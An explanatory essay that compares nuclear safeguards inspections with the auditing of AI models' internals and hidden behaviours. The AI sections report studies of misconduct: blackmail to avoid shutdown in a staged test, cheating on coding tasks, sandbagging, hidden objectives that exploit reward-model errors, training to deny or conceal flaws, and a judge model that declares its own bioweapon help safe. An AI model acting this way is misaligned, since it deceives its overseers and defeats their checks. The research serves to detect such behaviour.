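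The 90% figure holds only if the inspector recognises every falsified can. If the instrument detects a falsified can only half the time, the probability of catching the theft falls to about 66%. If it never does, the inspector can open all 100 cans and still find nothing. The IAEA therefore separates the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of identifying it, and a violation goes undetected if either step fails.

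The inspector also has to choose cans unpredictably, because a state that knew which 20 to expect could divert material from the others. The state might also borrow plutonium from another plant for the day of the visit, so that inspectors count the same material twice. To prevent this, the IAEA sometimes inspects two plants at once. At some fuel factories, the operator sends operating data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive on a random day at short notice. By then the operator has committed itself to figures that the inspectors can check.

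### When the books and the stock disagree

Inspectors can count cans, but many plants handle nuclear material as powder, gas or liquid. For these, the IAEA uses an accounting balance much like a shopkeeper's:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships out 480 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If the measured inventory is 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

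In a store of countable items, any difference between the records and the inventory needs an explanation. At a plant that processes powder or liquid, the two almost never match exactly, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors have to decide whether a difference of 3 kg is more than these effects could explain.

They start by estimating the standard deviation of the balance, which is the typical size of all the measurement errors combined. Suppose it is 2.4 kg. If the inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing is missing, they should raise an alarm when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.9 kg, so the missing 3 kg would not trigger it.

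A real loss has to be larger than 3.9 kg for the inspectors to be confident of catching it. If exactly 3.9 kg were missing, measurement errors would push the result below the threshold about half the time. To catch a theft 95% of the time, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations:

loss detected with 95% probability = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard deviation = 3.29 × standard deviation

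| Standard deviation of the balance | Alarm threshold | Loss that raises an alarm 95% of the time | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg | 3.9 kg | 7.9 kg | About 95% |
| 80 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg | About 6% |

At the plant with the 80 kg error, a theft of 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. Letting inspectors into every room would not make the material balance more precise, because measurement error limits its precision.

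The size of the loss that inspectors can reliably detect also depends on the false-alarm rate, here 5%. At 1%, which the IAEA's glossary gives as an example of the small value it generally uses, the loss would have to be about four standard deviations, or 9.5 kg at the more precise plant. Lyman would instead accept more false alarms to catch more thefts, as airports have done since the attacks of September 2001. But a false alarm at an airport delays a passenger by a few minutes, whereas one at a reprocessing plant may cast suspicion on a government, and a government that has faced several may stop taking them seriously.

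### The problem with large plants

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this calculation to large reprocessing plants in 1990. Lyman reports Miller's result for Rokkasho in Japan, a plant designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Miller assumed an error of 1% of the plutonium passing through, the IAEA's international standard at the time, and one stocktaking a year. The smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect with 95% probability was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

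The 1% standard still appears in a table in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, which also gives expected errors of 0.2% for enrichment plants, 4% for scrap stores and 25% for waste stores. Even with good instruments, the error at a large plant can be substantial, because 1% of eight tonnes is 80 kg. Thieves who know this can take small amounts over many months without falsifying the records, hoping that inspectors will attribute the shortfall to measurement error.

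A plant can measure its inventory more often, so that less plutonium passes through between balances. This helps to catch a sudden theft but is less effective against a slow one, because some measurement errors are systematic. A scale that reads slightly high will do so every month, and its errors add up along with the losses.

Lyman describes several plants where records of nuclear material stayed wrong for a long time. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator thought the material was stuck inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. Its system for measuring these deposits in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The agency therefore asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator refused until a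 campaign group made the discrepancy public. After a clean-up that cost $100 million, the operator reported in November 1996 that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

At the reprocessing plant in the same town, Japan admitted in January 2003 that 206 kg less plutonium had arrived than the shipping estimates implied. A few months later it revised the discrepancy to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the used fuel and 29 kg to decay into americium. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

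Accounting can also detect a problem that other systems miss, though slowly. A pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Some of the plant's safety indicators were broken, and its safeguards department was the first to notice a sign of the leak, an anomaly in the books in March 2005, eight months after the leak started.

No one has shown that any of these discrepancies was a theft, though the accounts could not have ruled one out at the time. Lyman works for an organisation critical of the nuclear industry, but most of his figures come from operators and governments, which had little reason to exaggerate them.

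The Japanese campaign group CNIC reports in *Data* that Japan's government has replied to such criticism by saying that inspectors also have seals and surveillance. This is a fair point, because although a camera does not measure plutonium, it can show a cask leaving by the wrong door, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how many tonnes the plant handles. CNIC answers that the material balance remains the core of safeguards, and that shortfalls too small to matter in one year can exceed a significant quantity over several.

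Jones (2020), in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, attributes the difficulty of safeguarding these facilities to the technology, because the processes that make reactor fuel can also make material for weapons. On this view, even a perfect material balance gives only a warning, and the state that receives it may have little time to act.

### Traces on surfaces

Material balances cover only what a state has declared. To look for undeclared work, inspectors depend heavily on environmental samples, most often swipes from surfaces. They work in pairs, with one wiping the surface with a cotton cloth and the other handling the packaging, because a speck of uranium from an earlier inspection could ruin the result. The IAEA assembles the sampling kits in a clean room for the same reason.

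The laboratory first screens each swipe for radioactivity. It can then dissolve the whole swipe and measure the average composition of the uranium on it, or analyse individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The average can miss a small amount of enriched uranium. If a swipe holds 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 60%, the average is 0.76% uranium-235, close to the natural 0.7%, but analysing the particles one at a time reveals the enriched one.

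To look for uranium in microscopic particles collected at a site, a laboratory can place the particles against a sheet of material and irradiate them with neutrons. Atoms such as uranium-235 split and leave tracks in the sheet, which technicians make visible by etching. In another technique, a beam of ions knocks atoms out of a single particle and an instrument sorts them by mass. Particles this small settle in cracks and dust, so a state that repaints a room or replaces its floor cannot be sure it has removed them all.

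Inspectors can learn a good deal from a short visit. At centrifuge plants declared to enrich uranium to no more than 5%, the IAEA can visit the centrifuge halls at short notice. Inspectors look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces to collect particles, under arrangements that keep the design of the machines secret. If the plant has secretly produced uranium at a higher enrichment, the samples may contain particles from that work, even if the operator has since returned the machines to normal.

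A particle alone doesn't show how it reached a site, however. It may have arrived on second-hand equipment or on somebody's boots. For example, inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran in 2003, and Iran said they had come in on centrifuge parts bought abroad. The IAEA's later analysis largely supported that account. A swipe can prove that a place has been in contact with processed uranium, but inspectors need other evidence to show how much there was and how it was used.

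### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found it in place, most recently in November 1990. At the same time, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Rosenthal and colleagues note in the first volume of their history that some of this work went on at the inspected sites, in buildings next to the ones inspectors entered.

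The covert programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired shots into the air. The next month Iraq admitted it had been enriching uranium, but said the purpose was peaceful. By autumn, after inspectors had seized documents, it conceded it had also done research on weapons.

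The earlier inspections had confirmed what they were designed to check, that the declared fuel was where Iraq said it was, but they gave no assurance about the building next door. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the agreement's limits on access and information, although they also criticize how the IAEA carried out its work.

The inspectors who checked Iraq's declared fuel in November 1990 correctly found that it was still there, but they had no way to tell what the government meant to do with it. In 1995 Iraq admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun a crash programme to turn this fuel into a weapon. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 stopped the programme before another inspection could find any fuel missing.

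Since 1999 the IAEA has also drawn its "broader conclusion" for some states, which depends on finding no sign of undeclared nuclear work. How reassuring that finding is depends on how thoroughly inspectors were able to search. Inspectors at Tuwaitha in 1990 could have reported seeing no sign of a weapons programme because they had access to so few places.

### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its initial report to the IAEA the following month, the country declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a hundredth of a significant quantity. It said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990.

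The samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant did not fit this account. The americium in the plutonium indicated several reprocessing runs in different years. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, although both should have come from the same fuel. The inspectors could tell that the declaration was wrong without finding any hidden plutonium, because North Korea had let them sample the plant's equipment and waste.

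The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. The IAEA said it might be grams or kilograms, which is the difference between a laboratory experiment and a bomb. The liquid and solid waste from reprocessing would have helped settle the question, because the amount of waste depends on how much fuel a plant has dissolved. American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had hidden waste at two sites near the plant.

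In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. It accused the agency of taking sides and acting on intelligence from the United States, which it regarded as an enemy. On 12 March it announced it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

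The complaint about intelligence was partly accurate, because the case for visiting those two sites rested on American photographs. But the mismatch came from samples the inspectors had collected themselves. The samples alone support the claim that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted, which is narrower than the James Martin Center's description of the discovery as a diversion of plutonium. The amount remained unknown because North Korea refused to open the waste sites.

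The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and now monitors the Yongbyon nuclear complex by satellite. In June 2025, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that the steam plant serving the reprocessing building had been running almost continuously since late January. The IAEA considered this one of several signs that North Korea was extracting plutonium again. Satellite images can show that a plant is working, but not how many kilograms of plutonium it has produced.

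### Iran, 2019–2020

Iran never brought its Additional Protocol into force, but it applied the protocol voluntarily from 2016 to February 2021 under its nuclear deal with other powers. This allowed the IAEA to request complementary access to places Iran had not declared. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at three of them, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. At each one they found particles of uranium that people had processed before it got there.

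Grossi told the board in June 2025 that Iran had also tried to "sanitize" the locations, which had hampered the inspectors' work. The clean-up evidently missed some particles. But inspectors could not tell from the samples who had brought the uranium there or what had happened to the rest, so the agency spent years asking Iran for explanations. In November 2024 the board asked the agency for a comprehensive assessment, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

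The IAEA concluded that the three locations, and possibly others, were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. It could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards. It did not claim that the particles showed a weapons programme under way in 2019.

Iran denies that it has any undeclared nuclear material or sites. It has said the allegations are based on documents forged by Israel, and has suggested that saboteurs may have contaminated the locations. According to Grossi, Iran repeatedly either failed to answer the agency's questions or gave answers that were not technically credible.

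Sabotage is hard to rule out from a swipe sample, because a planted particle looks the same as one left by years of work. Sabotage is a less convincing explanation for particles at three separate places, particularly if Iran cleaned those places before inspectors arrived. Outsiders cannot check the whole case, because the IAEA based its conclusion on all the information available to it, including some that it has not published. Only part of that information came from the swipe samples.

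## What can a developer do with full access to a model?

A developer can record every number that a model computes between a question and its answer, then change any of those numbers and run the model again. Recording the numbers is easy, and most of the research effort goes into working out what they mean.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's answer was 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

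The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has about eleven. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones, and a second step transforms each vector separately. The layer adds its results to what is already there:

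vector after the layer = vector before the layer + what the layer computes

At the first layer, a vector holds little more than the identity of its token. By the last layer, the vector for "is" holds what the model needs to predict the next token. The model multiplies this vector by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

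Anthropic has not published the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the size of Qwen 3.6 27B is public, and anybody can download its weights. It has 27 billion weights and 64 layers. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used it to check Anthropic's findings for Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). If each vector has about 5,000 numbers, which is typical for a model of that size, a developer who saves every vector after every layer gets:

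11 tokens × 64 layers × 5,000 numbers ≈ 3.5 million numbers

That is about seven megabytes, the size of a large photograph. Saving the intermediate results inside each layer would make the total several times larger. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the same calculation gives 32 billion numbers, more than the number of weights in the model.

### Why an exact record is not an explanation

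These numbers have no labels. A programmer who writes a variable called "legs" knows what it stores, but nobody decided what the 2,000th number in a model's vector should represent, and it probably doesn't represent any one thing.

Suppose a vector has only two numbers, and the model has learned to represent "spider" as (0.6, 0.8) and "ant" as (0.8, −0.6). Neither number stands for either animal, and the first is positive for both. To measure how much "spider" a vector contains, a researcher multiplies it by the spider pattern, number by number, and adds the results. The spider vector scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the ant vector scores 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Anyone who knows the pattern can read the concept exactly, but the two numbers can't be interpreted without it.

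Models seem to store more concepts than their vectors have numbers. A third concept, "web", could be stored as (1, 0), but it would overlap with the other two, so a vector containing only "web" would score 0.6 for "spider" and 0.8 for "ant". With thousands of numbers per vector, a model can store many patterns that overlap only slightly, and the false readings stay small as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers call the idea that models do this the superposition hypothesis. If it is right, inspecting a model one number at a time will never work well.

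### How researchers find the patterns

A probe tests for one concept the researcher chose in advance. To build a probe for Spanish text, a researcher runs several hundred passages through the model, half of them in Spanish, and saves the activations at one layer. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for the other passages from the average for the Spanish ones. The result is a pattern, and the researcher scores new passages against it as in the two-number example.

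The researcher then tests the probe on passages not used to build it. The passages also need to vary in other ways, such as topic, because if all the Spanish ones were about football, the probe might detect football rather than Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues point out that even a probe that passes may detect information that the model stores but does not use. A probe for an unintended objective also needs labelled examples of such an objective, which a developer may not have.

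A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second neural network, which researchers train on a very large number of saved activations. Its first half converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers called features, almost all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the activation from the few that are not. Training minimises:

loss = (activation − rebuilt activation)² + λ × sum of the features

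The number λ sets how strongly training favours short lists. In the two-number example, a good autoencoder would turn (0.6, 0.8) into a single active feature. A researcher, or another AI model, then looks at the texts in which that feature is strongest, and labels it "spider" if those texts are all about spiders.

Researchers can check how much of the original activation the rebuilt one misses, whether the label predicts where the feature will be active in new text, and whether strengthening the feature makes the model write about spiders. The training is expensive, though. Every label is also a guess based on examples, so a feature that is active in texts about spiders may respond to anything with eight legs.

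Researchers trace causal pathways to learn how the model got from the question to the answer, which neither method shows. They might run the model on a prompt about the number of legs on a spider and another about an ant, copy a single activation from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer moves from 8 towards 6. Repeating this for each layer and token shows where the animal's identity affects the answer.

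Doing this for every feature would take too long, so researchers use gradients to estimate many effects at once and draw the strongest ones in a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph for the spider prompt might run from "webs" through "spider" to "8". To check it, they suppress the "spider" feature and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, so a developer cannot assume that the model uses the same steps for a reworded question.

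Other methods describe activations in whole sentences. Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt that asks the model to describe it, or train a model to answer questions about activations. A third approach, the natural-language autoencoder, uses one model to write a description and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will match the original poorly.

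Descriptions can express relationships that a list of features cannot, but they take more work to produce and may contain invented details. The rebuilding test catches only some of these, because a false detail that barely affects the match can still pass. A fluent paragraph is also easier to believe than a list of numbers, even when it is wrong.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who worked on Anthropic's own models, looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. They calculated how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the last layer's vectors, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts, to separate a general tendency to say "spider" from the quirks of a single text. The average is a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

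word scores = output table × J × activation

The output table is the one the model uses to score the next token. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change.

For the prompt about webs, "spider" ranked high in the middle layers. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern in the activations with the "ant" pattern and let the calculation continue. The answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, the answer changed to match the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

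Swapping an intermediate concept could change the answer even if the model doesn't work in two steps. Nanda gives the example of a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The patterns for "France" and "Paris" may share a general Frenchness, so swapping the country would also swap part of the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the stack of layers, which suggests that the model computes the country first and then the capital.

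Nanda's replication only partly succeeded. He considers the core claims confirmed on Qwen, but swapping the answer there worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, possibly because his questions were too easy. He also failed to reproduce two of the most striking results. In one, the lens had shown Claude Opus 4.5 working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order, with 21 reaching the top of the list first, then 42, then 49. The other was about a model choosing rhymes before it writes the line. He says the failures may be due to his own mistakes or to a weaker model.

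The researchers also gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language a passage was in, Claude answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had ranked high in all these tasks, so a word can be on the list even when the model isn't using it.

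The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, which requires some count of the characters. But numbers appeared near the top of the lens's list only when the researchers asked how long a line was.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these results with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls some of the lens readings "hidden thoughts". That phrase suggests complete sentences with a speaker, but the lens produces a ranked list of single words.

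In the paper's most worrying example, a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, its internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" ranked high. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for words like these, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

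They conclude that recognising the test was one reason for the good behaviour, though in most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. Nanda is less sure, because removing these patterns may only stop the model from writing words such as "test", and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects part of the effect to be real. In the original runs where the model did not mention a test, it did not attempt blackmail either, so the missing words cannot fully explain the change.

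The lens misses most of what is in the model. The patterns it finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and in roughly the first third of the layers its lists are mostly noise. A concept needs a single-token name to appear as one entry, so "prompt injection" (an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads) shows up as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

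The 10% figure understates how much this part of the activations matters for some tasks. On 90 two-step questions, the researchers split each concept's pattern into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The researchers warn that a model might not need the readable part for a misaligned behaviour it has practised often enough, just as it doesn't for writing Spanish, and they do not claim that monitoring that part is sufficient. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, and would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses.

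### Changing the model

To swap one concept for another, a researcher has to interrupt the model in the middle of a calculation and alter it, which requires more than read access. Nuclear inspectors cannot do the equivalent because they may not operate a plant or direct its staff. If they suspect a reprocessing plant ran twice, they cannot rerun it with the same fuel and one valve closed to see what comes out.

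A developer can copy the model before doing anything to it. The copy has the same weights and behaves the same way, so the developer can damage it, retrain it or run thousands of versions side by side, and delete them all afterwards. Companies have reason to be wary of letting outsiders do this, because an outsider who can copy a model can steal it. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights.

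A developer who runs the same input through the same weights gets the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, and can also make the software repeat its random choices of tokens. The developer can therefore change one detail and keep everything else constant. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and says the pain is gone. At the same word in both versions, before the model had begun to reply, the lens listed "safe" for 1,000 milligrams and "dangerous" for 8,000. The dose must explain this change, because nothing else in the prompt differed.

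Altering an activation can put the model in a state that no real input would produce, so a wrong answer may mean only that the change damaged the model. As a control, researchers make changes of the same size in random directions, or check whether the model keeps its other abilities. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest readable patterns at every token, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but the model still classified the sentiment of a text about as well as before. General damage would probably have affected both tasks.

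Developers also keep earlier versions of a model, and can subtract the old weights from the new:

change = new weights − old weights

This leaves one number for each weight, but the pattern in them may be simpler. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) keeps only the strongest pattern in each table of changes. This helped considerably to expose hidden behaviour in models that had learned it from synthetic documents, but hardly helped with models that had learned it from example conversations. The study's second method, which compared only the two versions' word probabilities, performed equally well.

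A developer can also compare activations across versions of a model. In the Tylenol example, an earlier version, not yet trained as an assistant, showed no sign of a safety assessment while reading the message. Gurnee and colleagues also compared four versions of a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, in this case cheating on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked high at the start of its replies after it had trained on documents describing the cheats, but before it had practised them.

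The words could therefore reflect text the model had recently processed rather than a disposition to deceive. Nanda similarly says that training model organisms on a narrow subject may leave traces of that subject everywhere, making their flaws easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

### Evidence that needs no interpretation

A developer with full access to a model can learn some things about it without understanding its activations. Suppose the developer suspects that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below its ability, on a chemistry exam where it answers 30 of 100 questions correctly. The developer trains a copy on the right answers to 50 of the questions and tests it on the other 50. If the copy gets 45 right, the model probably knew the chemistry already, because 50 answers could hardly have taught the copy so much.

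*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that training on held-out correct answers reduces sandbagging, but that it is unclear whether anything similar could work for tests of alignment. A model can prove it has an ability by using it once. But if it behaves well after training on examples of good behaviour, it has shown only that it can behave well, which a model with an unintended objective could also do.

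FAR.AI built a model organism that always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions and denied having a hidden goal unless the questioner gave a password. Interrogating it without the password failed. A developer who still had the version from before this training could ask both versions the same physics questions and count how often each used the word. This would reveal the habit without access to activations, but only if the developer thought to ask about physics.

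Retraining can also test a theory about what goes on inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues argued that if a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task and trained it only on written reflections about how principles from Anthropic's constitution, its written guidance for Claude, applied to the task. After this training, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test that never asked it to reflect. When they suppressed the model's internal patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose back to 0.22. The lower score is evidence that the training worked on that test, whether or not the theory is right. Nanda liked the technique but thought that several other theories could have predicted the same result.

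### What the weights do not contain

The weights don't record the training that produced them. A weight of 0.5 may have started at 0.4 or at 0.9, and nothing in the finished file shows which. The developer cannot use the final weights to reconstruct the examples the model saw, the answers that raters rewarded, or the flaws that earlier versions had. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need the training data and documentation to trace a problem back to a dataset or a decision. A developer normally has these records, but unlike the weights, they can be incomplete.

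The weights also don't show what the model is connected to when people use it. The same model may answer trivia questions in one product and send emails in another, where a tendency to invent facts could be expensive rather than just a nuisance. A company can also add written instructions, a search engine, notes from earlier conversations, or filters that block certain answers without changing the weights. If the notes contain a mistake, the model may repeat it for months, and an inspector who examines only the weights won't find it.

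A complete record of a million conversations also contains no activations for future ones, any of which may include the only phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour.

Other systems can supply that phrase. FAR.AI trained a model to judge whether answers were dangerous. It judged nearly all of them accurately, but it always declared its own help with biological weapons safe, and it recognised its own answers without any label. When another model had given the dangerous answer, it correctly called the answer unsafe, so a developer who tested it only on other models' answers would have concluded that it was reliable.

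## How much has access to a model's internals helped auditors find hidden behaviour?

Researchers test auditing methods with auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask people who do not know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can check the auditors' answers, which nobody can do for a model trained in the ordinary way. Several games have given some auditors more access than others, and these games are the best evidence so far on how much seeing inside a model helps.

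### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams looked for a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The flaw concerned reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score another model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, which the model in training can learn to exploit. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

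The model also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the information that each earns a high score, so the researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The model readily admitted this at first, so they trained it not to.

Each team first investigated the model freely. The researchers then showed the teams one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams gave the correct cause and the list of mistakes. Anthropic says the team that failed had no training data. The rest of the table below relies on a reader's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

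| Team | Weights | Training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

We can't tell from the game whether team 4 needed the weights or the data, because it lacked both and no team had the weights without the data. Team 3 won without sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into labelled features), so they were not essential to winning.

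Anthropic attributes most of the auditors' success to the training data. A very small part of that data described the reward models' mistakes, and finding it was the breakthrough. A team could then read the list of mistakes or prompt the model for everything it had learned about them.

The best team found those documents with a sparse autoencoder, and one researcher needed only 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward models' mistakes. An ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the documents equally well when given the same sentence. Before trying that search, the researchers were astonished by the autoencoder method because it seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

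A second comparison favoured the autoencoder over semantic search. An auditor might notice chocolate in an omelette recipe and want to know why the model added it. A semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes. With the autoencoder, the researchers found that features about reward models' mistakes were active while the model wrote the recipe. By switching these features on and off, they showed that the features helped cause the model to add chocolate. Access to the internals therefore revealed a link that the data alone did not. However, the autoencoder had an advantage because its training had included the planted documents.

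The study involved one model and four teams, and Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams. It also doubts that a small set of documents would explain everything wrong with a real model.

### Replaying the game

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that can play repeatedly. An investigator agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the four teams' game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis, but when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

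Part of that gain may come from having more attempts. If ten independent attempts each have a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. A person or an automated system then has to recognise which of the ten reports is right.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to its agent winning the game. This is better evidence for looking inside the model than the human game provided, because the researchers could run the agent repeatedly with different tools. But they had developed the agent on the same game, so its scores may overstate its ability. A different agent, which only held conversations with its targets, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to get that result.

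Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of the game's original model because it belongs to Anthropic. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, using the same documents and a simpler form of training. Their version was less likely than the original to reveal its hidden behaviour. After being trained against admitting to the behaviour, it almost never mentioned reward models under automated questioning, even when the questioner had been given a description of the behaviour.

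Two techniques that had worked on the original model also failed on the replica. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it may not have learned to hold back, and had exposed the original in 1.2% of samples. The other has the model complete a sentence about "the assistant" in the third person, and had exposed the original in 11.4%. On the replica, both rates were close to zero in 100 samples of each.

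The model's outputs revealed nothing about the hidden behaviour, so the researchers used an existing sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents. Among the 20 strongest features, they found one that became active whenever the model exploited a mistake, whether by adding a country's population in brackets, writing unnecessary decimals or recommending a film. The same feature was active on the planted documents.

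The model's internals clearly held a trace that its answers did not, but it is much less clear that an auditor would have recognised it. In the unmodified Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry terms, so its usual label would not suggest cheating. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They did not run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team of auditors.

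### AuditBench

A test of one flaw in one model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, are obvious in nearly every answer. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

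The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method that only showed it answers without a confession or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. Using every combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method produced 56 models.

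Concealment training was necessary because the models sometimes confessed to their hidden behaviour. Before this training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%, according to a March 2026 summary of *AuditBench* by the same team. After the stricter method of concealment training, both rates were around 2% or lower. The data for that method contained an error that taught some models to invent replies from the user. The researchers corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The success rates below are from the corrected version.

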